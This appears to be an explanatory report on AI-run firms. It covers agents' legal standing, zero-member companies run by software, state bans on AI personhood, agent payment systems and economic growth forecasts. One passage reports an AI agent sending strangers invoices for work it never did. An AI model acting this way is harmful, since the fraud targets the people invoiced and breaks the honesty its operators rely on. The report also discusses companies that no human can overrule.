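A test of whether AI-run firms could transform an economy would have to measure growth from reinvested earnings. Profit and independence aren't enough, because a shop can break even for decades without growing. A firm that starts with $1,000 and reinvests a return of 5% a month would take almost 12 years to reach $1 million, while one that earned 20% a month would take a little over three. Suleyman's challenge of turning $100,000 into $1 million would require about 47% a month if the agent had half a year. Few human businesses grow that fast for long, so an agent could fail his test and still be a very good manager. It would be more useful to compare the agent with people who started similar firms with the same amount of money.

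The test would also need many firms, since most new businesses do badly whoever runs them. If one in 20 AI-founded firms succeeded, a trial of 15 would have a 46% chance of including no successes. With 100 firms, that chance would fall to about 0.6%. An investor could accept 19 failures for one success, particularly if the agents could then open the same business in a hundred other cities.

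## Whether AI agents may own, contract and pay

Andon Labs had to sign the lease for its AI-run shop in San Francisco because its agent, Luna, could not sign in its own name. An investor who wanted to open the same shop in a hundred cities would need somebody to sign the lease in each one.

To trade, a party must be able to own things, make contracts that a court will enforce, and pay and receive money. The other side must be able to check its identity, particularly if the goods arrive before the payment. If something goes wrong, there must be somebody to sue, preferably with assets a court can seize. In late 2026, AI agents can make payments, and companies are building ways to identify them. But agents can't own property, make contracts or be sued in their own right, so each must act for a person or company that can.

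### Acting for somebody else

*Operational Agency* (2026) explains that under current American law, AI is property. It has no rights or duties, and nobody can hold it directly liable. This is only a limited obstacle to using AI in business, because people do most business on behalf of another person or company, which lawyers call the principal. When a shop's employee orders 50 candles, the contract is between the shop and the supplier. When Luna orders them, courts would treat it as a tool that the company used, like the software that takes orders on a shopping website. In both cases the company owns the candles and owes the money.

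Liability is harder to assign when an agent does something nobody asked for. Hadfield and Koh point out that a principal usually answers only for what its agent had, or appeared to have, the authority to do. Few legal systems hold people liable for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent. Unlike an instruction to order 50 candles, an instruction to make $1 million sets almost no limits on what the agent may do.

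The agent that sent strangers invoices for work it had never done is a good example. If someone had paid, Bottleneck Labs could have argued that it never asked for fraud. The victim could have answered that the lab told the agent to make as much money as possible and gave it the means to send invoices. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes the same difficulty, that a founder who staffs a company with AI agents may be hard to hold liable for what they do.

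Layers of companies complicate this further. Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, told SAN (*States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*) that one legal person can own another. Whether the parent company is liable for harm its subsidiary causes depends partly on whether the two kept their affairs formally separate and whether the parent expected the activity that caused the harm.

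The European Union withdrew both a proposal for "electronic personhood" and a directive on liability for AI, according to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026). So in Europe too, an AI agent has to act through a person or a company.

### A company with no human members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that software can already get most of what it would gain from legal personhood. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, pointed out that Bitcoin lets software hold and spend money without a bank. A limited liability company (LLC) could supply the legal standing. This is a flexible kind of American company whose owners, called members, are normally not liable for its debts, and whose internal rules are in a private "operating agreement". Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

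1. A founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers the software, and any machines it needs, to the company.
4. The founder leaves.

The company can still buy a house or sign a contract, but nobody inside it can overrule the software. The software doesn't have to be intelligent, but it would need a lawyer on retainer, because a company that ignores a lawsuit loses by default.

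The legal scholar Matthew Scherer objects to the last step. He argues that a company stops being an LLC when its last member leaves, because statutes such as New York's define an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". Bayern replies that a definition can't override a statute's operative provisions, and that these allow for companies without members. Virginia lets people form an LLC with no members and sets no default deadline for adding one. Under a model act that several states have followed, a company must dissolve after 90 days without members, but its operating agreement can change that period. Even a dissolved company can own property and bring lawsuits for years while it winds up its affairs.

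Legislators allowed for empty companies partly so that lawyers could keep some ready, and a judge might well find it absurd to apply the same rules to a robot. Bayern responds by questioning how such a case would reach a judge. Suppose a robot's company buys a house for $350,000, and the neighbours find out eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000. It isn't clear what wrong they could sue over, or who should get the house if the court dissolved the company.

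Bayern also describes ways around the disputed step. The founder could set up two companies, make each a member of the other, and then leave both. Or the founder could pay 1,000 strangers a small sum to become members, require 990 of them to agree to any change, and pay 20 of them to always vote no. In a post on the University of Oxford's law blog, Bayern (2019) adds that leaving one human with formal power to change the agreement makes little difference if a contract forbids that person to use it. Only one state has to permit all this, because American courts apply the law of the state where a company registered to its internal affairs.

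Another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, objects to the consequences and has written that "the survival of the human race may depend" on rejecting Bayern's premises. Bayern treats the dangers of such companies as a separate topic and accepts that legislatures could repeal the provisions he relies on.

The versions with figurehead members seem harder to challenge than the company with none, because they use voting rules that are already common. But they add little to the speed of economic change, because a founder who stays on as the owner can give an agent just as much to do and keep the profits. Removing the members matters more for what happens to the money, since a company that owes nothing to any owner could reinvest everything it earned for as long as it existed, which is how a parallel economy would grow.

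### Laws that deny AI legal personhood

Several American states have tried to prevent AI from becoming a legal person. Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) bars courts, the legislature and other public bodies that can make rules or decide disputes from granting AI legal personhood or recognising it. The ban also covers land, plants, weather and nonhuman animals. Utah defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of an individual or any other kind of person, so the ban covers a company's rights as well as a human's.

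Idaho acted first, with the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022). The resulting statute, Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), forbids granting personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". It doesn't revoke the status of corporations and other entities that Idaho law recognised before July 2022.

In *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, Liebman (2026) describes how Representative Tammy Nichols warned her Idaho colleagues about orangutans with legal rights and trees that own themselves. Business was not the main concern, and Nichols later gave individual accountability as one of her reasons, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*.

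Neither statute mentions companies run by AI. In Bayern's scheme, the company is the legal person, and the software only makes its decisions. A Utah court could rule that dealing with such a company amounts to recognising AI as a legal person, or it could treat the company as an ordinary LLC. Idaho's clause about existing kinds of companies would make the second ruling easier to reach in Idaho. The legal scholar Linda Halsey, whose work Liebman cites, sees a conflict between Idaho's ban and the legal personhood of corporations run by AI, and wants Idaho to repeal the ban.

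In June 2026 The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counted nine states that had introduced or enacted such laws, but these differ in content and status. Liebman notes that North Dakota's legislators removed the ban from their bill before passing it. Tennessee had already enacted its law in April, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025). Oklahoma's bill passed one chamber easily, but in June HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) quoted the bill's sponsor as hoping to bring back some of his ideas in new versions.

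| State | What the law or bill does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Forbids granting personhood to AI | Enacted in 2022 |
| North Dakota | Gives a general definition of "person" | Enacted in 2023 |
| Utah | Forbids public bodies to grant or recognise AI personhood | In force since May 2024, with a court challenge pending in June 2026 |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI, software and machines from "person" in state law | Enacted in April 2026 |
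| Oklahoma | Would deny AI personhood | Passed the House 94–2 in March 2026 |
| Ohio | Would bar AI from owning property or running companies | In a House committee in August 2026 |

Ohio's bill would affect business most. Under the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, nobody could appoint an AI system as an officer, director or manager of a company. AI could not own property, including bank accounts and digital assets, and anything it earned would belong to whoever was responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. The owner or user who directed the AI would be liable for any harm it caused, and the developer would be liable only for defects. The Ohio Senate's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood* shows that the bill had not left committee by August.

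This would stop a shop like Luna's if "manager" means anyone who runs a business from day to day, because Luna would lose its job. If the word means the formal position, a person could take the title and approve whatever Luna recommended.

The Ohio bill's liability rules would probably matter more than its ban on AI managers. Suppose somebody owns 1,000 AI-run companies with $1,000 in each, and one of them causes $50,000 in damage. If that company is uninsured, the victim can normally collect only its $1,000, although the owner has put $1 million into the group. Under the bill, the victim could pursue the owner by showing that the owner had deliberately left the company with too little money to pay.

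### Paying by card

Visa's system for AI agents, Visa Intelligent Commerce, keeps a person involved in each purchase. A user first registers her card with the agent. The bank that issued the card verifies her identity, and she creates a passkey, a login stored on her device. Visa's *What is Agentic Commerce?* explains that she can unlock the passkey with her face or a fingerprint. Visa then supplies a token, a substitute for the card number that works only for that agent.

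Suppose she asks the agent for shoes. According to Visa, the purchase goes as follows:

1. The agent finds a pair and she approves the purchase with her passkey.
2. The agent requests payment details for that amount at that shop, and Visa checks the request against her instruction.
3. The agent enters the details at the shop's checkout.
4. The shop asks for the money, and Visa checks that its request matches the details the agent received.

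The shop also needs to distinguish a customer's agent from a fraudster's bot. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains how merchants can recognise the cryptographic signature of agents that Visa has approved. According to PYMNTS's *Visa Maps a Path to Agentic Commerce That Feels Familiar — and Safe*, the signature can include limits on the amount, the timing and the kind of merchant. A user could therefore in principle approve a range of purchases in advance, which would save time but leave more to the agent's judgment. Visa describes the product as still in development and deployment and gives no figures for what agents have bought.

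### Paying with digital currency

A system called x402 suits agents that buy from other software. It is named after 402, an old and little-used web code meaning "Payment Required". An agent might request data that costs a tenth of a cent from a website. The site returns the code and its payment terms. The agent signs an authorisation to pay in USDC, a digital currency meant to stay worth one US dollar. A company known as a facilitator then submits the authorisation to a blockchain, a public ledger of transactions, and covers the transaction fee.

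A person or company has to put money into the agent's digital wallet and let the agent sign payments. The agent can then keep buying until the money runs out, without needing approval for each payment. The ledger shows which wallet paid, but not who controls it.

Supporters cite the hundreds of millions of x402 payments as evidence that an economy of AI agents has arrived. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined every x402 payment they could identify on Base, one of the main blockchains that carry them, from September 2025 to June 2026. They found 136.7 million payments in 280 days, worth $44.1 million in total, or about 32 cents each. Most of them were not sales to an independent customer:

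| Payments on Base | Share of payments | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A wallet paid itself, or the money circulated within a closed group of wallets | 21.2% | $23.9 million |
| Payer and recipient belonged to the same linked group | 63.8% | Part of the remaining $20.3 million |
| No link found between payer and recipient | 15.0% | Part of the remaining $20.3 million |

Ling and colleagues call only the payments in the top row fictitious. Payments between linked wallets might come from a legitimate platform moving money among its customers' agents, but they aren't evidence of outside demand either. Only $187,861 demonstrably reached a service they could name, so real trade was between that figure and $20.3 million. The lower figure is about $670 a day, less than a third of the dollar value of the AI that OpenAI's median researcher uses daily.

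The payment count is easy to inflate because the facilitators pay the fees. Anyone could have reproduced all 136.7 million payments for about $356,000 in fees, and some programmes reward people for making transactions. Test payments also make sellers look busier than they are. Coinbase's catalogue listed more than 25,000 things that agents could buy on Base, but the listings pointed to only 811 recipients. Of those, 624 had ever received a payment and 249 had earned at least $10.

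These figures show that agents have a working way to pay but little reason to use it yet. In the trials of AI-run firms, too, agents could take payments but found few customers. Payment technology is probably not what limits agents in late 2026.

### Identity, records and somebody to sue

Hadfield and Koh think the missing institutions are more basic than payment systems. Much of trade depends on official identity. China's Qin dynasty imposed surnames in the fourth century BC so that it could tax people, and in ancient Athens only registered citizens could own land or ask a court to enforce a contract. Today companies have to register before they can sue or be sued, and credit ratings need such registers too. Agents had nothing equivalent when Hadfield and Koh wrote in September 2025. Visa's signatures are a start, but they only help a shop decide whether to accept an order.

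Hadfield and Koh describe two ways to give an agent's trading partners somebody to sue. A government could require each agent to have a registered person or company that answers for everything it does. This would need new liability rules to deal with harm that the owner couldn't foresee. Or the government could make agents legal persons, as it did with corporations, and require them to hold assets that a court could seize.

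*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) works out the first of these in detail. Every agent would have to be registered to a legal person, and nobody could register an agent that acts for itself. If an agent lost its owner, its credentials would expire and every participating system would reject it. The design could accept agents as legal persons if the law changed.

An owner who is liable for everything her agents do will probably watch them closely and give them less freedom, which slows growth but protects customers. Giving agents assets of their own would let them act more freely. But an agent with $10,000 has little to lose from a fraud that might bring in $1 million, so courts would face the same problem as with companies whose owners deliberately underfund them.

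Records of past behaviour could help, since an agent that cheated would lose future business. But Hadfield and Koh warn that a permanent record might exclude an agent forever because of one accidental breach, while a weak system would let agents erase or fake their histories. Copies and upgrades make this worse. An agent's owner can replace its underlying model overnight, and the new model may be more willing to cheat, so a clean record earned with the old one is poor evidence of how the agent will behave, even if it keeps its name.

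Hadfield and Koh also think governments may want to license agents to work in areas such as law, finance and critical infrastructure, much as they license doctors. Agents might have to pass tests first, or trade only on approved platforms where regulators can watch them. To set sensible standards, regulators might need to know how AI companies train their models, which the companies now treat as a trade secret.

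### By design or by accident

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, use two distinctions to describe what might emerge. An economy of agents can come about because somebody designed it, or by accident as more people use agents. Its border with the human economy can also be open, so that money, goods and crises cross it easily, or closed. The trading trials of 2025 and 2026 and the fast forecasts provide examples:

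| | Open border | Closed border |
|---|---|---|
| By design | Project Deal, where agents traded employees' real belongings | Vending-Bench Arena, where agents compete in a simulation |
| By accident | Agents that buy and sell in ordinary markets | Agents that trade mostly with each other because dealing with people is impractical |

Tomašev and colleagues expect AI agents to form an accidental economy, with an open border to the human one, unless people change course. This worries them partly because agents act too quickly for people to supervise. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading seems to have turned a fall in share prices into a collapse. Hadfield and Koh say it wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. With an open border, a similar failure among agents could spread to ordinary businesses and savers.

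One remedy they discuss is a special currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. They don't want to block exchange completely, since an agent economy cut off from the ordinary one would be of no use to people. But no bank can limit the exchange alone, because if it refuses to serve agents, another can take the business. The banks would have to act together, or a government would have to make them.

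The open border is also the faster way to start, because agents can use existing shops, suppliers and banks. The robot economy that Kokotajlo and Lifland describe would start this way, and governments would deliberately create special economic zones to speed it up.

### How often a person has to act

The effect of these rules on speed depends mostly on how often they require a person to act. Suppose one person works 2,000 hours a year, and the law requires only her signature when a company opens. If each signature takes ten minutes, she can open 12,000 AI-run companies a year. If she also has to review each company for two hours a week, she can manage about 20. If an insurer needed her to approve every payment and each approval took five seconds, the ten thousand claims from one storm would take her almost 14 hours.

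Requiring every company to have a human owner would therefore do little to limit the number of AI-run companies. It would make one person answerable for far more than she could know about, and probably far more than she could pay. Bans on AI personhood would also do little to limit these companies, because an agent can work for a human-owned company without being a legal person.

Other people can slow AI-run firms down more, by refusing to deal with them. A bank can refuse to open the 12,000 accounts, a landlord to sign the lease, and an insurer to cover a business that nobody supervises. They may stop refusing once AI-run firms have a good record and pay well. Regulators don't face the same pressure, because they don't lose customers by withholding a licence. Corgi needed a licence to sell insurance, while an online shop needs much less permission, so the law will probably delay AI-run firms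 much more in some industries than in others.

Some of this delay is a political choice. A government could license AI-run insurers as soon as their agents passed a test, or it could require human adjusters indefinitely, even if AI made fewer mistakes. Voters might have good reasons to prefer human adjusters, such as wanting to complain to a person or keep people in work. Legislators can also put time limits on restrictions. Tony Rost, who wrote the article in The Regulatory Review, suggests that bans on AI personhood should expire after ten years unless legislators renew them, but none of the nine states' laws and bills contains such a clause.

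Competition between governments will push them to let AI agents own, contract and pay, because founders can register a company wherever the rules suit them. But American insurers generally need a licence in each state where they sell. Ohio can therefore refuse to let a company without members insure anybody in Ohio, even though it can't stop Virginia from registering that company.

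## How the answer changes forecasts of speed

Even if every government let AI-run firms own property, sign contracts and sell whatever they liked, people might still have to do some of the work. These bottleneck tasks, which economists also call "weak links", would limit how fast output could grow. Forecasts of 3% and 30% growth differ largely in how many of these tasks people would still have to do, and for how long.

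### Nine free tasks out of ten

A hypothetical company with 100 workers fits ten kitchens a week. Each kitchen takes ten tasks, including measuring the room, drawing the plan, ordering the parts and installing the cupboards, with ten workers assigned to each task. Then AI makes every task except installation almost free.

If nobody changes jobs, the company still finishes ten kitchens a week, because ten installers can't install more than they did before. The other 90 people have nothing to do. If all of them learn to install cupboards as well as the original ten, the company finishes 100 kitchens a week. That tenfold gain is the most it can get, however good AI becomes at drawing plans.

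Narayanan and Kapoor expect the reorganisation that moves those 90 people to take decades, and growth depends heavily on how long it takes. With equally capable AI, a tenfold gain averages 29% a year if it takes nine years, 8% if it takes 30, and 4% if it takes 60.

Most products are less rigid than this. When plans are free and installation is scarce, customers may choose kitchens that take more design and less fitting. The elasticity of substitution, which Demirer and colleagues estimated for programmers and AI, measures this flexibility. Economists write it as σ, and it is zero for the kitchen company. Suppose people still do a share *f* of equally important tasks, and AI does the rest in unlimited amounts at no cost. As long as σ is below 1, output rises by a factor of

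(1/*f*)^(σ/(1−σ)) if nobody moves, and

(1/*f*)^(1/(1−σ)) if everybody moves to the remaining tasks.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, derive the formula for people who stay put, and Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, derive the one for people who move. With one task in ten left to people, they give:

| σ | Output if nobody moves | Output if everybody moves |
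|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | 10 times |
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |

Moving people multiplies output by another factor of ten in every row. The value of σ matters just as much, and nobody knows it well. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. Erdil and Besiroglu think 0.45 to 0.87 is plausible, based on research into how easily machines replace labour in the economy as a whole. Ease of replacement across the economy differs slightly from σ, because a firm can replace labour by automating more tasks even when the tasks themselves are hard to swap for one another. Erdil and Besiroglu also warn that unlimited AI is a generous assumption. In 2023 they estimated that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the number of people working in the United States.

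### Why earlier automation did not speed up growth

Average American income has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, a period that included the arrival of electric light, cars, antibiotics and the internet. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Conversable Economist's summary of an article by the economist Charles Jones, notes that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its users are not 100 million times more productive.

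Weak links can explain this. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones describe an economy in which firms automate the same fraction of the remaining tasks every year. A fixed number of workers concentrate on fewer tasks, so they get more of each one done. If σ is 0.5 and investment supplies enough machines, automating about 1% of the remaining tasks each year produces growth of about 2% a year, which can continue for centuries without speeding up. Growth of 30% a year would require automating about 12% of the remaining tasks each year, which would leave people with about a quarter of their original tasks after a decade.

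In one simulation, workers still earn about two-thirds of all income when machines do nearly everything. Automated goods become so cheap that people spend little on them, and most spending goes to work that machines can't do. Farming has already followed this pattern, as its share of both output and jobs shrank when machines took over the work.

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much automation has contributed to growth. In their model, a firm hands a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as a person, so the switch itself produces no gain. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve at least three percentage points a year faster than people do. They calculate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the later growth in total factor productivity would not have happened, even though the existing machines would have kept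 improving. With σ at 0.1, the figure drops to 57%. Both figures depend on ChatGPT's estimates of how many tasks businesses automated each year, a measurement Jones and Tonetti themselves call heroic.

They estimate small gains from AI. Software makes up about 2% of American output, and free, unlimited software would raise output by only about 2% if σ were 0.5. They put the work that people do at computers at a third of output, and if AI did all of it, output would rise by less than a fifth with σ at 0.3. Conversable Economist reports that in Jones's article, AI that replaces half of the economy's inputs raises output by 19%, which is what the formula gives for a σ of 0.2. However, all these calculations assume that the replaced office workers stay idle. If they retrained as electricians or nurses, output would rise further.

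Jones and Tonetti also simulated the future, with AI doing a growing share of research as well as production. If machines keep improving as they have in American business generally, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income in the model then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In practice, growth would accelerate until something outside the model stopped it. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth speeds up only after AI has taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

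Critics mostly accept the model's logic but question its inputs. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than Jones allows, and so forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that the model spreads new ideas equally over all tasks, whereas companies would aim their research at whichever bottleneck cost them most. The model also has no digital workers whose numbers grow with investment, and its settings come from decades when AI could do very little. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model with them. Leaving out digital workers is still a serious omission, because slow growth in human labour holds the economy back in these simulations.

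### If AI did every task

As long as people do even one essential task, the number of people limits output. If AI and robots did everything, firms could build workers as they now build machines, and growth would depend on how fast both multiplied:

growth rate = share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of AI and machines − share that wears out

For example, suppose a dollar's worth of AI workers and machines produces $1.75 of output a year, the owners reinvest 20% of that output, and 5% of the stock wears out each year. The economy then grows by 30% a year, even without new inventions.

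Erdil and Besiroglu checked whether such numbers are realistic. Using an estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second, and the price of chips in 2023, they calculated that an AI worker would cost about $15,000. At that cost, growth would exceed 30% if AI workers were as productive as average Americans and people reinvested about a fifth of output, as is normal in rich countries.

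The estimate for the brain is extremely uncertain. If it were ten times higher, an AI worker would cost $150,000, and growth of 30% would be unlikely at that price. But Erdil and Besiroglu cite research showing that the price of computing halves about every two and a half years, so a tenfold higher estimate would delay that growth by roughly eight years. They left out the cost of robots, which many tasks would need.

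New ideas would speed up growth further. A second factory needs its own machines, but it can use the same ideas as the first. Doubling the stock of AI workers and machines would therefore raise output directly and also increase research. Research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, but Erdil and Besiroglu find that, even allowing for this, growth would accelerate as long as doubling the workers and machines raised output by at least 60%. In Aghion and colleagues' model, full automation of research likewise leads to infinite income in a finite time.

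Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as a year in which world output is at least 30% above its previous peak, and they give it about even odds of happening by 2100. In their 2025 interview with Patel, they expected this growth to come within the existing economy, and much faster in some countries than in others, mainly because regulations differ. China grew by more than 10% a year by building factories and adopting new technology while its workforce barely grew. With AI, the workforce would grow too, so they think growth could be much faster than China's.

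Natural resources would eventually stop this explosive growth, but they leave room for a couple of decades of it. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that sunlight could supply about a thousand times the energy people use now, and that the world has nearly a hundred times as much habitable land as people have built on. At 30% growth and with no improvement in efficiency, the economy would reach the energy limit in about 26 years and the land limit in about 18. Physical laws could limit some industries sooner. Aghion and colleagues note that computers became about 100 billion times faster after the Second World War, while power stations improved only modestly.

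Erdil and Besiroglu's reply about regulation is weaker. They cite England's ban on the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, which smugglers defeated. But the ban was meant to keep machines from foreigners, not from England's own factories. A better comparison would be a country that kept a profitable technology out of its own economy, as many have done with nuclear power. They answer that AI would be worth far more than nuclear power, so governments that restricted it would fall behind those that didn't.

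They take a shortage of trustworthy AI more seriously. If people had to keep a quarter of all tasks because AI couldn't be trusted with them, and σ were a third, output would rise only eightfold even if everybody moved to those tasks, or about 11% a year over 20 years.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts that AI could learn most jobs without doing them. The internet contains a great deal of finished code, but for most other work it has only descriptions and advice. Nobody has recorded the steps of negotiating with a hostile supplier, for example, in a form a model could learn from. So AI labs could automate their own research and still need to deploy their models throughout the economy to get the data. This is a bigger problem for *AI 2027*, in which the AI learns nearly everything inside the lab, than for Erdil and Besiroglu, who already expect wide use of AI to supply the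 data.

Even if AI eventually does everything, most of the gain comes at the end. In the formula with σ at 0.5 and all workers moving to the tasks that remain, output is four times its original level when AI does half of all tasks, 100 times when it does 90%, and 10,000 times when it does 99%. Real gains would be smaller because AI's capacity would be limited, but the largest would still come last. Steady progress in automation could produce decades of ordinary growth and then a few years of very fast growth.

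### Two paths in numbers

Suppose ordinary adoption takes the share of firms that use AI well from 10% to 90% in 20 years, and that AI makes each of them 20% more productive. This adds about 16% to total output and raises average annual growth from 3% to about 3.8%. Even if AI doubled each of these firms' output, growth would average just under 6%.

Now suppose adoption is irrelevant, and a machine economy starts at 0.01% of the size of the rest, which grows by 3% a year. On a world scale, that is a little over $10 billion of output. If the machine economy doubles every year, it reaches 1% of the rest after about seven years and equals it after about 14. If it doubles every three years, it needs about 23 years to reach 1% and 46 to catch up. In the yearly case, the growth of total output would look like this:

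| Year | Machine economy, as a share of the rest | Growth of total output over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 3.0% |
| 7 | 1% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 8% | 10% |
| 12 | 29% | 25% |
| 14 | 108% | 53% |

After seven years, total growth is about 4% on both this path and the path of ordinary adoption, so an economist looking only at total output couldn't tell which path the economy was on. After another seven years, the difference would be obvious.

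It is therefore a mistake to dismiss the machine economy for starting small, since its initial size is a poor guide to its later path. But the assumption that it will double every year needs support, because it produces the whole result. The best support so far is Binder's estimate that doubling takes about a year, which requires robots that can do all the work.

Early growth is also a poor guide to later growth. Waymo can plan to double its fleet in six months because it buys cars, chips and electricity from an economy thousands of times larger. By year 12 in the table, the machine economy would be too large to grow that way and would need its own mines and chip factories. If its doubling time lengthened from one year to three when it reached 1% of the size of the rest of the economy, it would take about 30 years to catch up, twice as long as in the table.

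### The forecasts side by side

The published forecasts are hard to compare because they predict different things. Some give a date for AI that can do everything people can, some give a date for AI that can survive without people, and some predict how fast output will grow.

Economists' forecasts for the next decade are mostly low. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. They also cite a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who changed some of his assumptions and got 0.7 points. Executives of AI companies expect much faster change. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

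| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | April 2025 | Transformative economic effects take decades |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | November 2025 | People outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years |
| AI Futures Project | November 2025 | AI that can do virtually everything people can: median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 from three members |
| Patel | December 2025 | AGI within a decade or two |
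| Cotra | 2026 | Self-sufficient AI more likely than not by about 2036 |
| Lee | 2026 | Self-sufficient AI: median about 2076, under 10% by 2046, 10–20% never |
| Erdil | 2025 | AI can do all remote work by about 2045 |
| Besiroglu | 2025 | The same by about 2040 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2023 | About even odds of explosive growth by 2100 |
| Acemoglu | 2024 | Less than 0.1 points a year added to productivity growth over a decade |
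| Aghion and Bunel | 2024 | 0.7 points a year added over a decade |
| Jones and Tonetti | March 2026 | Growth of 2.5% in 2075, or nearly 10% in 2040 if all machines improve like computers |

Forecasters can expect capable AI to arrive late and still expect fast growth once it does. Erdil and Besiroglu gave later dates than the AI Futures Project, but they expect AI to transform growth. In early 2025, they argued that AI had gained about one major ability every three years, and that each had taken roughly a thousandfold increase in computing power. They thought computing power could grow only another thousandfold to ten-thousandfold before data centres and power stations took up a substantial share of the world's output. That argument is now somewhat dated, because agents have improved very quickly since. Besiroglu said that $500 billion in revenue for OpenAI would change his mind considerably,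 but $100 billion would not.

Lee's date is late partly because he thinks even a fully capable humanoid robot would need another 10 to 20 years to go from prototype to hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable machines, as he said in a joint interview with Cotra. Turning a forecast for AGI into a forecast for growth therefore requires at least two more estimates, of how long the first robots and factories take to build and how fast they double after that. If AGI arrived in 2033 and immediately started a machine economy 0.01% the size of the rest of the economy, yearly doubling would make the two equal in about 2047. Doubling every three years would delay this until about 2079.

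Growth figures may also give little warning. In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that rules in large industries such as housing and medicine could keep AI out of much of the economy even as AI kept improving. Measured growth would then stay low until some AI became powerful enough to act without anybody's permission, and the change would be sudden. Before that point, if AI could operate freely only in industries that produced 5% of output, and it doubled their output in five years, total growth would rise by only about one percentage point a year.

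Yudkowsky's argument is a good reason not to treat low growth as proof that AI is weak. But it isn't evidence that a sudden change is coming, because growth would also be low if AI couldn't do the work. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to hold back growth for several decades, because governments would see how much they were losing.

### What both camps expect, and the latest American figures

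In July 2025, members of both camps looked for firm disagreements about the near future at a two-day workshop and were surprised to find none. In November they published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work by itself and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything they do, but faster and more cheaply.

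Both camps, including the *AI 2027* group, agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. When AI takes over one task, the people who did it can usually move to another, and something else becomes the bottleneck. Industries hand tasks over gradually, as they build the necessary systems and come to trust the AI. The kitchen company is an example of this pattern.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it within the next decade, because it would be better than people at moving to new tasks. They don't expect this, because they think AI can become that capable only through long experience in the real world. The *AI 2027* group still expected fast progress, though its members' median dates had moved two to four years later since April 2025.

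The two camps also agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that most people would still have jobs early that year. They thought AI might exceed human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, but still sometimes fail to book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They share some policy advice too, such as that governments should watch for a lab secretly using AI to improve AI very quickly.

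So for the next few years, both camps predict roughly ordinary growth. The latest US productivity figures fit that forecast. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years.

Total output is a less useful guide at the moment because companies are spending so much on AI. A new data centre adds to output in the year it is built, even if the AI inside never does anyone's job. If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour would probably be rising unusually fast, and it isn't. Tawil notes that some economists, including Erik Brynjolfsson and Jason Furman, think AI has begun to affect productivity, while others dispute this.

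Slow productivity growth is not much evidence against fast change later. Measured productivity can understate gains while firms reorganise, a pattern called the J-curve. A machine economy that started at 0.01% of the whole economy and doubled every year would add only 0.01 percentage points to growth in its first year. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, the future in which machines eventually do everything looks the same for the next 75 years as the one in which they never do.

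The faster simulation is easier to test. If all machines started to improve as fast as computers have, growth would already be above 4% a year and would pass 6% by 2030. A strong quarter or two, boosted by data centre construction, wouldn't show that this was happening. If growth is still near 2% in 2030, the simulation will have been wrong, but a machine economy that started small could still be a few years from showing up in the figures.
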